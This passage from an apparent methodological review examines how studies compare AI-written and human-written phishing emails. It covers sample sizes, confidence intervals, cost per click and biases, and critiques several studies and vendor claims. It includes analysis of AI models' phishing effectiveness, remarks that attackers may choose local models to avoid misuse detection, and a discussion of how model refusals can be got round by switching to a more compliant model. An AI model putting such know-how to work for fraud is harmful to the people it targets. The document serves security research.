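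Experiments on persuasion face a harder version of this problem when participants quit. In the first experiment of *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), 32 people dropped out of the arm that talked with a debunking AI, compared with three from the arm that had an unrelated conversation and none from the arm that read a list of information. Nobody knows what the missing people would have believed by the end, so the researchers kept them in the main analysis by assuming that their beliefs had not changed. They also calculated bounds on how far the result could move if the extra people who stayed in one arm had been unusually easy or hard to persuade.

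The same method shows that the delivered figures alone can't establish whether the AI's tailored emails worked better than its generic one. The tailored emails had a higher delivery rate, which amounts to about 264 extra deliveries. If none of those 264 recipients clicked, the tailored emails beat the generic one by 4.5 points among comparable recipients. If all of them clicked, the tailored emails lost by about the same margin. Both cases are extreme, and the second is absurd, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about those 264 recipients.

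Phishing researchers can avoid the assumption by counting every email sent, because they know that nobody clicked on the undelivered ones. This measures something slightly different, because the click rate then depends on delivery as well as persuasion, and a technical fault on the day of sending would count against whichever arm it hit. The whitelist also removed one obstacle that real attackers face. That probably made little difference here, because the university's filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it on their attacks.

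Dividing clicks by emails opened is riskier, because the wording of the email can affect who opens it. In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested emails that seemed to come from inside a large American university, as if an attacker had taken over a colleague's account. In one comparison, a human and GPT-4 each wrote an email with a fake job offer. Of those who received the emails, 4.5% clicked in the human's and 4.8% in the AI's. But fewer people opened the AI's email, so the rates among those who opened the emails were 8.2% and 10.2%. The AI's relative lead therefore grows from 8% to 25% from the same clicks. Bethany and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every rate as a share of recipients.

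### The richest profiles

Czybik and colleagues were surprised that the people about whom the AI wrote the longest profiles were only half as likely to click as the others, even though the AI could in principle tailor emails to them best. The table compares each subgroup with its own controls. It combines the two generic emails and gives results as shares of emails delivered.

| Length of profile | AI, tailored | Generic | Ratio |
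|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 2.3 |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 1.8 |
| Long | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 1.2 |

The emails themselves could explain the halving of clicks. Czybik's team measured how much wording carried over from the web pages to the profile and from the profile to the email. The team argues that when the AI had more material, it paraphrased, drifted off the subject and lost the details that make an email feel personal. The measurements support this only weakly. The typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a short or medium one, a difference too small to explain the drop in clicks. Profiles departed further from their sources as the material grew, but that change was already large between the short and medium subgroups, whose click rates were almost the same.

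The researchers also mention that people with a large public presence may be more alert to phishing or may handle email differently. If caution were the whole explanation, they should also have clicked less often on generic emails, but they clicked about as often as the people with short profiles. However, each of those two rates is based on ten clicks, so the study could have missed a considerable difference. A third possibility is that prominent academics receive so many invitations to conferences and collaborations that one more hardly interests them, while a password reset matters to them as much as to anyone.

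Researchers cannot tell from this experiment which explanation is right because they did not assign the amount of information at random. People with long profiles differ from people with short ones in seniority and many other ways. To test the explanations directly, researchers could choose people with plenty of public information and randomly give the AI either all of it or a few facts. If the emails based on a few facts did better, the cause would be how the AI handles long profiles.

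### Assigning people who could get either message

Researchers can avoid the main problem by first deciding who could receive every kind of message being compared, then randomising only among those people. This was easier for Bethany and colleagues because none of their emails needed a personal profile. Any of the university's 9,129 employees could receive any of six emails, three written by a human and three by GPT-4, and the security team drew employees in random order. Supervisors made up 15.1% of those who got a human's email and 15.3% of those who got the AI's, which suggests that the groups were alike. The AI's emails got clicks from 12.2% of recipients and the human's from 10.9%, and a difference in who received them is unlikely to explain that gap.

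At Braunschweig, the researchers could have randomised among the people with public information without sending any more emails. After drawing the human's 100 targets, they had 3,910 of these people left, and put 3,310 in the AI's tailored arm and 300 in each generic arm. An even split would have put about 1,300 in each of the three arms. If the click rates among delivered emails had stayed at 10.4% and 6.8%, the p-value for the difference between them would have been about 0.001 instead of 0.06. The people without public information could still have received generic emails, as a separate group with its own results.

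As with assignment, researchers should choose the denominator before sending any emails, and they should use the same one for every arm. The number of emails sent is the safer choice for the main result. If researchers publish the numbers sent, delivered and clicked for each arm, as Czybik and colleagues did, readers can calculate click rates with a different denominator.

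## How many people and how many messages are enough?

Comparable groups and a fixed denominator protect an experiment from bias, but chance still affects the result because the recipients are a sample of the people who might have received the emails, and the emails are a sample of those the AI or the human might have written. A study with thousands of recipients can still test only two emails.

### What 101 recipients can show

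The four arms of Heiding's 2024 experiment had 24 to 26 people each, so one person's click moved an arm's click rate by about 4 percentage points. In the journal version, Heiding and colleagues added a 95% confidence interval for each arm. The same method shows that the AI's true click rate, measured at 54% of messages sent, could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 71%. The range is 35% to 72% for the human experts and 4% to 29% for the control email.

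Claims that the AI beat one arm or matched another are about differences, which need their own intervals. If p₁ and p₂ are the click rates in two arms with n₁ and n₂ people, the 95% interval for the difference is approximately:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

| Comparison | Clicks | Difference (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI minus control | 14 of 26, 3 of 26 | +42 | +20 to +65 |
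| AI minus human expert | 14 of 26, 13 of 24 | 0 | −28 to +27 |
| AI with human help minus human expert | 14 of 25, 13 of 24 | +2 | −26 to +30 |

The AI's emails clearly did better than the control email, but how much better is uncertain. Their click rate could reasonably be anywhere from 1.5 to 14 times the control's, so the true value of "350% better" could be anywhere from 50% to 1,300%.

The comparison with the experts is much less informative. If the experts' true click rate was 54%, the AI's could have been as low as 26% or as high as 81%. The significance tests in Heiding and colleagues' results table compare each arm with the control, but none compares the AI with the experts.

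The experiment was too small to compare the AI's emails with the experts'. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. Heiding's team calculated that 100 to 125 participants would give them 80% power to detect a large effect. That was reasonable for the comparison with spam, which they expected hardly anyone to click on. But with 25 people per arm and an expert click rate of 54%, the study had 80% power only if the AI's true click rate was at least 89% or at most 17%. If the AI's true rate had been 20 points higher than the experts', a study of this size would have failed to detect the difference about seven times in ten.

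The effective sample sizes may have been even smaller. Only 60 of the 101 participants clicked or claimed their reward within a week, and any who never saw the email provided no evidence about its wording.

In the expert arm, eight of the 11 people who got the email with the faulty link clicked, compared with five of the 13 who got the correct email. With groups this small, chance could plausibly explain even this 34-point gap (exact test, p-value of about 0.12).

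### Finding no difference is not finding equality

The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that two emails are equally good, because an experiment with five people per arm hardly ever finds a difference, even when one exists. To show equivalence, researchers have to choose a margin in advance, which is the largest difference they would consider unimportant, and then show that the true difference lies within it. They usually check whether the whole 90% confidence interval fits inside the margin. For the AI and the experts, that interval runs from −24 to +23 points, so calling them "on par" is justified only if one considers a gap of 24 points unimportant.

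Suppose that the margin is 10 points and that both true click rates are 54%. For an 80% chance of showing equivalence, each arm needs:

n = 2 × 0.54 × 0.46 × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 426

The 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence to 5%, and the 1.282 provides the 80% chance of success. At a click rate of 50%, where the requirement is highest, roughly 430 people per arm would be enough, about 17 times as many as the experiment had. A margin of 5 points would require four times as many people. If the AI were actually 3 points ahead, showing that the gap was under 10 points would take about 630 people per arm, because the true difference would be closer to the margin.

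The margin also has to suit the click rate. A margin of ten percentage points may be sensible when half the recipients click, but it is useless when only 4% do, as with the generic emails at Braunschweig. An AI that tripled that rate to 12% would still be within the margin.

### One email standing for many

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described a common mistake in research on language. An experimenter might time people reading a few nouns and a few verbs, then draw a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general, using statistics that allowed only for differences between people. Clark called this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" because the calculation treats the chosen words as if they were the only ones of interest. In 2012 Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny showed that social psychologists often made the same mistake with photographs, stories and other stimuli,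 and that it could produce false positives far more often than the intended 5% of the time. They recommended statistical models that treat both the people and the stimuli as samples.

A phishing study that uses one AI-written email and one human-written email compares only those two emails. One may have a better subject line or a more tempting offer, and the same author might have written a weaker email the next day. Adding recipients makes the estimated click rates for those two emails more precise, but it doesn't show how well the next email from either author would do.

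The size of the problem depends on how much one author's emails vary. If s is the standard deviation of their true click rates, k is the number of emails per author and n is the number of recipients per author, the margin of error for the difference between the authors is:

1.96 × √[2s²/k + 2p(1 − p)/n]

The first term shrinks only when researchers add emails. In this invented example, the click rate p is about 11% and s is 2 percentage points.

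| Emails per author | 250 recipients per author | 5,000 recipients per author | 50,000 recipients per author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±7.8 points | ±5.7 points | ±5.6 points |
| 10 | ±5.8 points | ±2.1 points | ±1.8 points |
| 50 | ±5.5 points | ±1.5 points | ±0.9 points |

Sending ten emails per author to 250 people is about as informative as sending one email per author to 50,000. The table also overstates how informative the one-email design is, because it assumes that researchers know s, which a study with one email per author cannot estimate.

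Tailoring partly solves the problem of testing too few messages, because every recipient gets a different email. Heiding's AI arm had 26 emails, although they all came from one model and one set of instructions, while the expert arm had only one email. If results across the templates the experts could have written had a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error for the difference between the AI and the experts would grow from ±28 to about ±34 points. Each generic arm at Braunschweig also used a single email.

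One email is enough when the question is about that email, such as when a security team wants to know whether staff would fall for a message already circulating. Drawing a conclusion about what AI can write requires more emails.

### Nine thousand people and six emails

The university experiment by Bethany and colleagues had 9,129 recipients but only six emails, which covered three topics based on earlier attacks on the university. In one, a supervisor asked the recipient to enter information about professional development. In another, an official university address offered to reserve eyewear for a solar eclipse. In the third, an unfamiliar colleague offered remote work. A communications professional and GPT-4 each wrote one email per topic from the same short brief. The researchers then edited the professional's drafts to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, personalisation and urgency.

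The table gives clicks as shares of recipients, with confidence intervals calculated from the published counts.

| Topic | Human | AI | Difference (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's request | 334 of 1,541 (21.7%) | 318 of 1,490 (21.3%) | −0.3 | −3.3 to +2.6 |
| Eclipse eyewear | 106 of 1,591 (6.7%) | 153 of 1,479 (10.3%) | +3.7 | +1.7 to +5.7 |
| Job offer | 68 of 1,520 (4.5%) | 73 of 1,508 (4.8%) | +0.4 | −1.1 to +1.9 |
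| All | 508 of 4,652 (10.9%) | 544 of 4,477 (12.2%) | +1.2 | −0.1 to +2.5 |

The topic and sender affected clicks far more than the author did. About 22% of recipients clicked on the supervisor's request and 5% on the job offer, regardless of who wrote the message.

The AI's overall lead comes entirely from the eclipse emails. Without them, the human's click rate is 13.1% and the AI's is 13.0%. GPT-4 may be better at writing about current events, it may have produced one good draft, or the human may have written one poor one. A single pair of emails on the topic is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

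In their table of tests, Bethany and colleagues mark the overall difference in clicks as statistically significant. But the test statistic, 1.84, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07, so the mark looks like a mistake.

The abstract describes the AI's emails as equally effective as those "written by communications professionals", which is a fair summary for these six emails. The overall interval rules out an AI lead of more than about 2.5 points, although a lead of that size would still be nearly a quarter of the human's click rate. But only one professional wrote the human emails, and another might have done better or worse.

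The evidence is much weaker for a claim about AI and human emails in general. A simple way to account for variation between topics is to treat the three topics as the sample and average their differences of −0.3, +3.7 and +0.4. The average is still about 1.2 points, but the 95% interval now runs from −4.1 to +6.6. Three differences give such a poor estimate of how much topics vary that the multiplier in the margin of error rises from 1.96 to 4.3. The interval is rough because the researchers chose the topics deliberately rather than at random. Even so, it suggests that over a wider range of topics the AI might do more than a third worse than the human or 60% better.

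### More organisations

A university is also only one organisation. Weinz, Zannone and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats*, ran simulations at three companies of different sizes, using a conventional phishing email, one with a QR code, and one that an AI wrote using public information about the company. Czybik and colleagues list the study at 36,699 participants, about four times as many as in Bethany's study.

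Repeating a comparison at several companies shows whether the result depends on one workplace, but it adds few messages. The AI's email was an invitation to a staff survey on a subject the company had been publicising. If each company got one version, as the researchers' procedure suggests, the study tested three AI-written emails, all on one theme.

The total also includes some very small groups. The smallest company received only about 60 emails, or about 20 of each kind if the researchers split them evenly. Czybik and colleagues say the study found click rates above 30%, "particularly in smaller companies", but they don't say whether these are shares of emails sent, delivered or opened. In a group of 20, a 30% click rate would mean six people clicked, and the confidence interval would run from about 15% to 52%.

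Most large studies cover only one or two organisations, according to *Different Seas Different Phishes* (Pohlmann, Urban and Große-Kampmann, 2025). The paper analysed phishing simulations at 36 organisations over three years, with more than 68,000 delivered emails, and found that success rates differed substantially between scenarios and between sectors. A result from one scenario at one university may therefore be a poor guide to results at a bank.

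### Matching the difficulty

Researchers who cannot send dozens of different emails can at least try to make the AI-written and human-written ones equally hard to recognize as phishing. They can rate this difficulty with the Phish Scale, developed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Raters look for signs of phishing in each email, such as misspellings, suspicious links and odd formatting. They also judge its "premise alignment", or how well its story fits the recipients' work. The hardest emails to recognize have few such signs and a story that fits well.

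*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) used the scale in an experiment with 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. Each employee received one of 19 emails. The click rate was 7.0% for emails rated easy to spot and 15.0% for those rated hard. A study that compared an easy human-written email with a hard AI-written one could therefore find about twice the click rate for the AI's email, even if authorship made no difference.

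The scale is only a rough guide. It sorted the 19 emails into three levels, and emails at the same level can still differ. The ratings also depend on judgement. Two of the company's security staff rated each email separately, then settled disagreements by discussion, with a third colleague if necessary. Another organisation would have to redo the ratings, because a story that fits a financial company may make no sense in a hospital.

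The evidence for the scale has the weakness that Clark described. Rozema and Davis report a p-value below 0.001, but they calculated it by treating about 12,000 recipients as the sample. Their claim is about emails, and there were only 19. The p-value therefore overstates how certain we can be that the scale would work as well on another 19 emails.

Matching can also remove part of the effect a study is meant to measure. If AI helps attackers partly by eliminating misspellings and awkward formatting, then choosing AI and human emails with the same number of cues removes that benefit from the comparison. It is better to give the AI and human writers the same premise, then rate the cues in the finished emails and report those ratings as a result.

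### Colleagues and subgroups

The formulas above assume that each recipient decides independently, but people in the same department share managers, habits and training, so their responses tend to be alike. This matters most when researchers send everyone in a department the same email. The sample then has to be larger by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people per department and ρ is the share of the variation in clicking that lies between departments. Bethany's university had 302 departments with about 30 people each. If ρ were 0.02, sending one email to each whole department would mean that 9,129 people provided only as much information as about 5,800 independent ones.

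Bethany's team avoided most of this loss by drawing individuals in random order, so colleagues in one department could get different emails. Rozema and Davis went further and balanced their groups across departments.

Neither method stops colleagues from talking to each other. At the smallest company in Weinz and colleagues' study, 11 employees contacted the IT managers about the suspicious emails. Rozema and Davis grouped their results by email and by recipients' training, and in 36% to 55% of these groups somebody reported the email before anybody clicked. If an early report leads to a warning, one alert person can lower the click rate among everyone who has not yet opened the message. A warning about the human-written email could also make people suspicious of the AI-written one. Adding recipients does not average out these effects, because one warning can change the click rate for a whole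 email.

Researchers with a large sample are also tempted to divide it into many small groups. Bethany and colleagues compared ten groups of departments and nine groups of jobs. Human resources and payroll had the highest click rate of any job group, 14.3%, but that was six of 42 people, with a confidence interval from 7% to 28%. Student workers were just behind at 14.1%, with an interval of only 13% to 15% because there were 3,193 of them. Small groups often end up at the top or bottom of such rankings because chance affects their rates most. The department ranking also contains an error. The text puts the college of architecture first at 13.3%, but the table shows the college of business at 16.9%.

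These breakdowns combine the human and AI emails, so they do not show whether any group is especially vulnerable to AI. Finding out takes many more people. If researchers split the sample into two equal halves and compare the AI's lead in each, the margin of error for the difference is about ±2.6 points, twice the ±1.3 for the overall lead.

Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. If AI and human emails were equally effective everywhere, 20 independent tests would still have a 64% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. When Bethany and colleagues compared AI and human emails, they guarded against this with a correction that sets a stricter standard when there are more tests. The AI's lead with the eclipse email easily meets that standard, with a p-value of about 0.0002. But the correction accounts only for chance differences among recipients, so the lead could still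 come from one good draft.

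## Did the human and the AI each get a fair chance?

Even with well-matched recipients and plenty of emails, a comparison misleads if one side had a poor writer. AI looks better than it is when the human was hurried or unskilled, and worse when the model was weak or knew nothing about its targets.

### Sixteen hours against five minutes

In 2023 X-Force Red, an IBM team that companies hire to test their defences, compared one of its own phishing emails with one by ChatGPT. Stephanie Carruthers, who led the test, sent each email to more than 800 employees of a healthcare company, according to IBM. SecurityWeek's *The $64k Question* reports a click rate of 14% for the human email and 11% for the AI email. It is unclear from the published figures whether these are shares of emails sent or delivered. IBM concluded that humans had won narrowly.

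Carruthers's team and ChatGPT had very different information. The team searched the company's blog, its employees' reviews and LinkedIn, and found a new wellness programme and the person who ran it. Their email was a survey about that programme. ChatGPT got no facts about the company beyond its industry, and its email was about career advancement, written as if from a human resources manager.

Carruthers credits the human win to emotional intelligence, personalisation and a shorter subject line. But the personalisation came from research that the AI had no chance to do, and anyone could have shortened the AI's subject line in seconds. The test therefore doesn't show who would have won if both writers had known about the wellness programme.

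IBM also reports that ChatGPT produced its phishing email in five minutes from five prompts, while IBM's own team usually takes about 16 hours to write one. The 16 hours include research, which the AI skipped, and the five minutes exclude the time spent preparing the prompts. Carruthers told SecurityWeek that she had spent hours on them and that "the first ones I produced were garbage". An attacker could reuse the prompts on other healthcare companies, so the time saved depends on how many companies the attacker targets.

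With 800 people per arm, the 95% confidence interval for the human lead of 3 points runs from −0.2 to +6.2, so chance could explain it. The difference in reporting rates is clearer. Of the people who got the human email, 52% reported it as suspicious, compared with 59% of those who got the AI email. The interval for that gap runs from 2 to 12 points, though each side had only one email.

TechRepublic reports that the company's average click rate was 8% in phishing tests, which mostly used templates, and that X-Force Red's average across its clients was 18%. The AI email therefore did better than the company's usual template, while the human email did worse than X-Force Red's usual work. Either these employees were unusually wary or this was not one of the team's best emails.

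### How hard should the human try?

Czybik and colleagues at Braunschweig gave their phishing expert seven minutes per target to write tailored emails, five for reading and two for writing, which was much less time than IBM's team had. The expert and the AI each read up to five websites per target and used the same invented senders, so their information was matched much more fairly than in IBM's study. The human still got clicks from 24% of delivered emails, compared with the AI's 10%.

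The human result is probably not an upper bound on what more advanced models might achieve, although Czybik and colleagues call it one. Someone with two minutes to write an email is not working at the limit of human skill, and a better model could exceed that limit anyway.

Students wrote the human messages in the Brigham Young University research covered by KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds*, and trained operators played the scammers in the romance-scam study that Gaetano (2026) describes in *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans*. Real attackers range from beginners to intelligence services, so each group resembles some of them. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) avoids having to choose stand-ins for attackers by comparing AI emails with real spear-phishing emails from an industry database. However, participants only rated how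 suspicious the emails looked, and the study did not measure whether anyone would click.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of human persuaders matters. In this political persuasion experiment, AI models and five groups of people argued for policies in text chats. The table shows how far each human group moved opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

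| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 16 hours of paid research, 7 hours of practice | 9.7 |

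The AI models moved opinions by about 13 points, nearly three times as much as the random workers did but less than one and a half times as much as the coached debaters did. Comparing the same models only with the random workers would have made the AI's advantage look far larger.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the debaters typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. This helps explain the AI's advantage, but a scammer would have no reason to impose these limits. The result also applies more to chats than to phishing emails, because the recipient of an email doesn't wait while the sender writes it.

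Researchers can match the human and the AI on time, money or best effort, and each choice measures something different. Matching on time helps isolate writing skill, but few attackers would give a person and an AI the same amount of time.

Giving the human and the AI the same budget is closer to the choice a fraudster faces. The AI emails at Braunschweig cost about 3 cents each, which would pay for three seconds of human work at the American wage in Heiding's profit model ($34.55 an hour). On that budget, a fair test would use a template for the human side, as Heiding's second experiment did.

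The researcher took 11 hours and 40 minutes to write 100 emails, which got 24 clicks. At the same wage, that is about $17 of work per click, while the AI's 330 clicks cost about 30 cents each. At the world-average wage of $2.25 an hour, the human's cost falls to about $1.10 per click. So although the AI clearly lost on click rate, it was between 4 and 56 times cheaper per click, not counting the work of building the system and checking its emails.

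Comparing the best human effort with the best AI effort is the right test for modelling an attacker who badly wants to get into one organisation and can spend days on it. IBM's test comes closest on the human side, with 16 hours of work, but it did not put a comparable effort into the AI.

### What the AI had to work with

In the Braunschweig study, Czybik and colleagues deliberately used weak AI models. The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, and ran on a single graphics card. The smallest model extracted facts from web pages, and larger ones wrote the profiles and emails. The researchers assumed an attacker would avoid online services to keep the operation secret, and the university's privacy rules also favoured local models. They chose each model by looking at a small sample of its output, without an extensive comparison.

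In a small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models did, so Czybik and colleagues describe the AI's click rate as a lower bound for more advanced models. One expert beat a particular set of small models, with a click rate of 24% to their 10%, but this is little evidence of how that expert would do against a stronger system.

Small models may still be a realistic choice for some criminals. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports that cybercriminals generally lack the money and computing power for the most advanced AI. But cost alone would not stop them from writing emails with a commercial model, because Heiding's team paid only about four cents per email to use one. Secrecy is a better reason to choose a small model, since a company that runs a model online may be able to detect misuse.

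Commercial models may also refuse the task. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked recent models to argue for harmful positions, including on radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied on the most extreme topics, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request. The results show how a comparison between models can measure willingness instead of ability, although these were not phishing requests.

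Suppose a model refuses to write 40 of 100 requested emails, and the 60 it writes get 12 clicks. Its click rate is 20% if the study counts only the emails it wrote, and 12% if the study counts every request. The 20% rate measures how persuasive the emails are, while the 12% rate also reflects how often the model refused. An attacker who can switch to a more compliant model can avoid those refusals, so a study should report them separately.

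Human help can also blur the comparison. At Braunschweig, GPT-4o wrote three drafts of the generic AI email, and the researchers picked the one that best suited the experiment. They also read every tailored email and removed four. Choosing among three drafts takes little time for an attacker who sends one template to thousands of people, but reading thousands of individual emails would use up much of the time that AI saves.

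Researchers can handicap the human in a similar way. Bethany's team edited the professional's drafts to resemble GPT-4's, which made the comparison of wording cleaner but also removed some of the decisions that an experienced professional might have made better than the AI.

### Did AI overtake elite humans?

The best-known claim that it did comes from Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training. Hoxhunt sends simulated phishing emails to its customers' employees and records the share of recipients who click. It compared AI with its own "red team", specialists who imitate attackers, in three rounds:

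| Round | AI | Human | AI compared with human |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 2.9% | 4.2% | 31% lower |
| November 2024 | 2.1% | 2.3% | 9% lower |
| March 2025 | 2.78% | 2.25% | 24% higher |

In the first round, the specialists and ChatGPT had one afternoon to write emails from the same brief. Hoxhunt sent four pairs of emails to 53,127 people in over 100 countries. Hoxhunt kept the emails to simple text with little branding because ChatGPT could not imitate logos, so the specialists lost a tool they would normally have. Hoxhunt also admitted that it had not yet worked out how to write the best prompts.

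Hoxhunt said in a press release (2023) that humans outperformed AI "by 69%", and SiliconANGLE repeated the figure in *Study finds humans beat ChatGPT when creating phishing attacks* (2023). The click rate for human-written emails was 45% higher than for AI-written ones. The 69% is the AI rate as a share of the human rate.

In the later rounds, Hoxhunt tested a different kind of AI, an agent that received details such as each recipient's role and country, according to its report *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025). Hoxhunt kept refining the agent's models and prompts, and the agent sent 70,000 emails in each round. Its tasks were to invent new attacks and to improve attacks that humans had written. Hoxhunt does not give separate results for the two tasks, so the AI's score may include emails that humans first wrote.

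Hoxhunt describes the human side in much less detail. It does not say how long the red team worked in 2025, whether the team had the same information about recipients as the AI had, how many emails it wrote or how many people received them, so readers cannot tell whether the AI beat the specialists' best work or a few templates they wrote quickly.

Hoxhunt says AI improved by 55% relative to humans between 2023 and 2025. It adds the AI's 31% deficit in 2023 to its 24% lead in 2025, but that sum isn't the percentage improvement. The ratio of the AI's click rate to the human rate rose from 0.69 to 1.24, an increase of about 80%.

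All of that rise comes from the fall in the human click rate. The AI's rate fell by 4%, from 2.9% to 2.78%, while the human rate fell by 46%. If the human rate had stayed at 4.2%, the AI's rate would still have been about a third lower.

Hoxhunt argues that the relative result matters more than the absolute rates, and there is a good case for this. If employees became much better at spotting phishing, an AI that kept its click rate steady must have improved. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* reads the falling click rate on human-written phishing as a sign that people learned to spot such emails, and points out that all of these people had Hoxhunt's training.

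But this argument works only if the human emails were equally good in every round. A weaker set of human emails, or a set that included some emails employees had already seen, would also have lowered the human rate. Hoxhunt could have told these explanations apart by resending some of the 2023 emails in 2025 to people who had never seen them. If those emails had also got far fewer clicks than in 2023, it would have meant that recipients had become harder to fool.

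The last two rounds provide better evidence of progress because Hoxhunt used the same general method in both. The AI's rate rose by about a third in four months, while the human rate hardly changed. With 70,000 emails per round, chance differences among recipients can't plausibly explain the AI's rise. The March 2025 result supports the modest claim that Hoxhunt's refined agent got about five more clicks per thousand recipients than the human emails it was tested against, but it doesn't establish that AI had overtaken elite attackers in general.

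Hoxhunt had a commercial interest in both results. In 2023 it said that humans were still ahead and that training worked. It ended its 2025 report by advertising the AI agent as a training product and saying that Hoxhunt's kind of training protects people where "compliance-based" training falls short. But as Osterman notes, the experiment had no group with compliance-based training. This doesn't make the click rates wrong, but a company has little reason to publish details that would weaken its sales pitch. SecurityWeek's *AI Now Outsmarts Humans in Spear Phishing, Analysis Shows* presented the 2025 result as a general finding about AI and humans.

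### Results age quickly

Hoxhunt published its first result on 15 March 2023, one day after OpenAI released GPT-4. Academic studies take longer to appear, so the models they test can be nearly two years old by publication.

| Study | AI tested | Approximate age of the model at publication |
|---|---|---|
| Hoxhunt, 2023 | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 4 months |
| IBM, 2023 | ChatGPT, version not stated | Under a year |
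| Heiding and colleagues, first experiment | GPT-4 | 5 months (preprint), 12 months (peer-reviewed) |
| Heiding and colleagues, second experiment | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with GPT-4o for research | 5 months (preprint), 20 months (journal) |
| Hoxhunt, 2025 | Not stated | Unknown |
| Czybik and colleagues | Llama 3.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4, all small versions | 19 to 23 months |

Every model named in the table is now several generations old, so the human wins at IBM and Braunschweig are less informative about current models than the tie in Heiding's second experiment. A newer model might win where an older one lost to humans. Where an older model already matched them, a newer one probably would too, unless it refuses or people have become warier. However, the tie in Heiding's experiment was too imprecise to establish much even at the time.

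AI developers have begun to test more recent models on people. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation among the severe risks the company tracks. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments behind the company's tests of Gemini 3 Pro. Across nine studies, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered questions about public policy, finance or health. Some discussed the questions with the AI, while others read information cards that also favoured one side.

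Akbulut's team gave Gemini a hidden goal and varied its instructions. One version told it to use specific manipulative techniques, and another told it not to deceive people or invent facts. The team could therefore measure how much the instructions mattered. But no participants talked to a human persuader, so the experiments can't show whether Gemini is better or worse at manipulation than a person.

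Hackenburg and colleagues included skilled humans and tested recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but measured opinions and charitable donations, not responses to fraud. Even for persuasion in general, Linch (2026) writes in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that it is surprisingly hard to know how capable AI is today, or was three months ago.

Hoxhunt's *Fight AI with AI*, a product page updated in July 2026, says the company's agents beat elite red teams at phishing again in 2026. The page does not give click rates for either side or name the models.

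## Who took part, and what had they been told?

The people who receive the emails can also make an experiment's results misleading. Students, trained employees and retired people may respond differently to the same message, and people who know a test is coming are likely to be more careful. Asking for consent affects both problems, because researchers can then study only the people who agree and have to tell them something about the experiment. They can test a whole workplace off guard if they don't ask, but that means deceiving people who never agreed to take part.

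### Students, staff and paid panels

Many academic experiments take place at universities, where participants are easy to reach but younger than most people with savings to steal. Age seems to affect how likely people are to click. *Informing, simulating experience, or both* (Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues, 2019) reports on a test email sent to 10,929 employees of the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs. Employees aged 46 and over were almost 15 percentage points more likely to click than those aged 16 to 25. *Social Phishing* (Jagatic and colleagues, 2007) reports a slight difference in the other direction among students at Indiana University, but all of them were between 18 and 24.

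The Indiana students were also unusual because the researchers picked people who had revealed a lot about themselves online. The researchers wanted a sample that resembled the usual victims of phishing rather than the student body.

Heiding and colleagues recruited the 101 participants in their 2024 experiment with flyers and university mailing lists, and offered a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. The recruits expected marketing emails, so people who dislike such emails had a reason not to sign up. Participants may therefore have been more willing than average to open a message from a stranger.

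Employees can't select themselves in this way when their employer enrols everyone, but many have had training, including everyone in Hoxhunt's comparisons. The effect of training is uncertain. Marketplace's *Why cybersecurity training isn’t enough to stop phishing hacks* (2025) reports that training reduced the likelihood of a successful attack by just 2% among nearly 20,000 health workers at the University of California, San Diego. If that is typical, past training hardly affects the results. Baillon's team found a much larger effect from recent reminders.

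Researchers who use paid online panels often exclude members who answer carelessly. *Careless Participants Are Essential for Our Phishing Study* (2021) examined this practice with 600 people on two such platforms. According to the paper, the exclusions may remove people who belong in the research, because attention probably affects whether someone notices phishing.

Screening can also change the measured advantage of AI. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 panel members are careless and fall for 30% of phishing emails, whoever wrote them. The other 800 fall for 10% of AI emails and 2% of spam. Across the whole panel, AI emails succeed 14% of the time and spam 7.6%, a ratio of 1.8. If the researchers exclude the careless members, both success rates fall, but the ratio rises to 5.

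### Older volunteers

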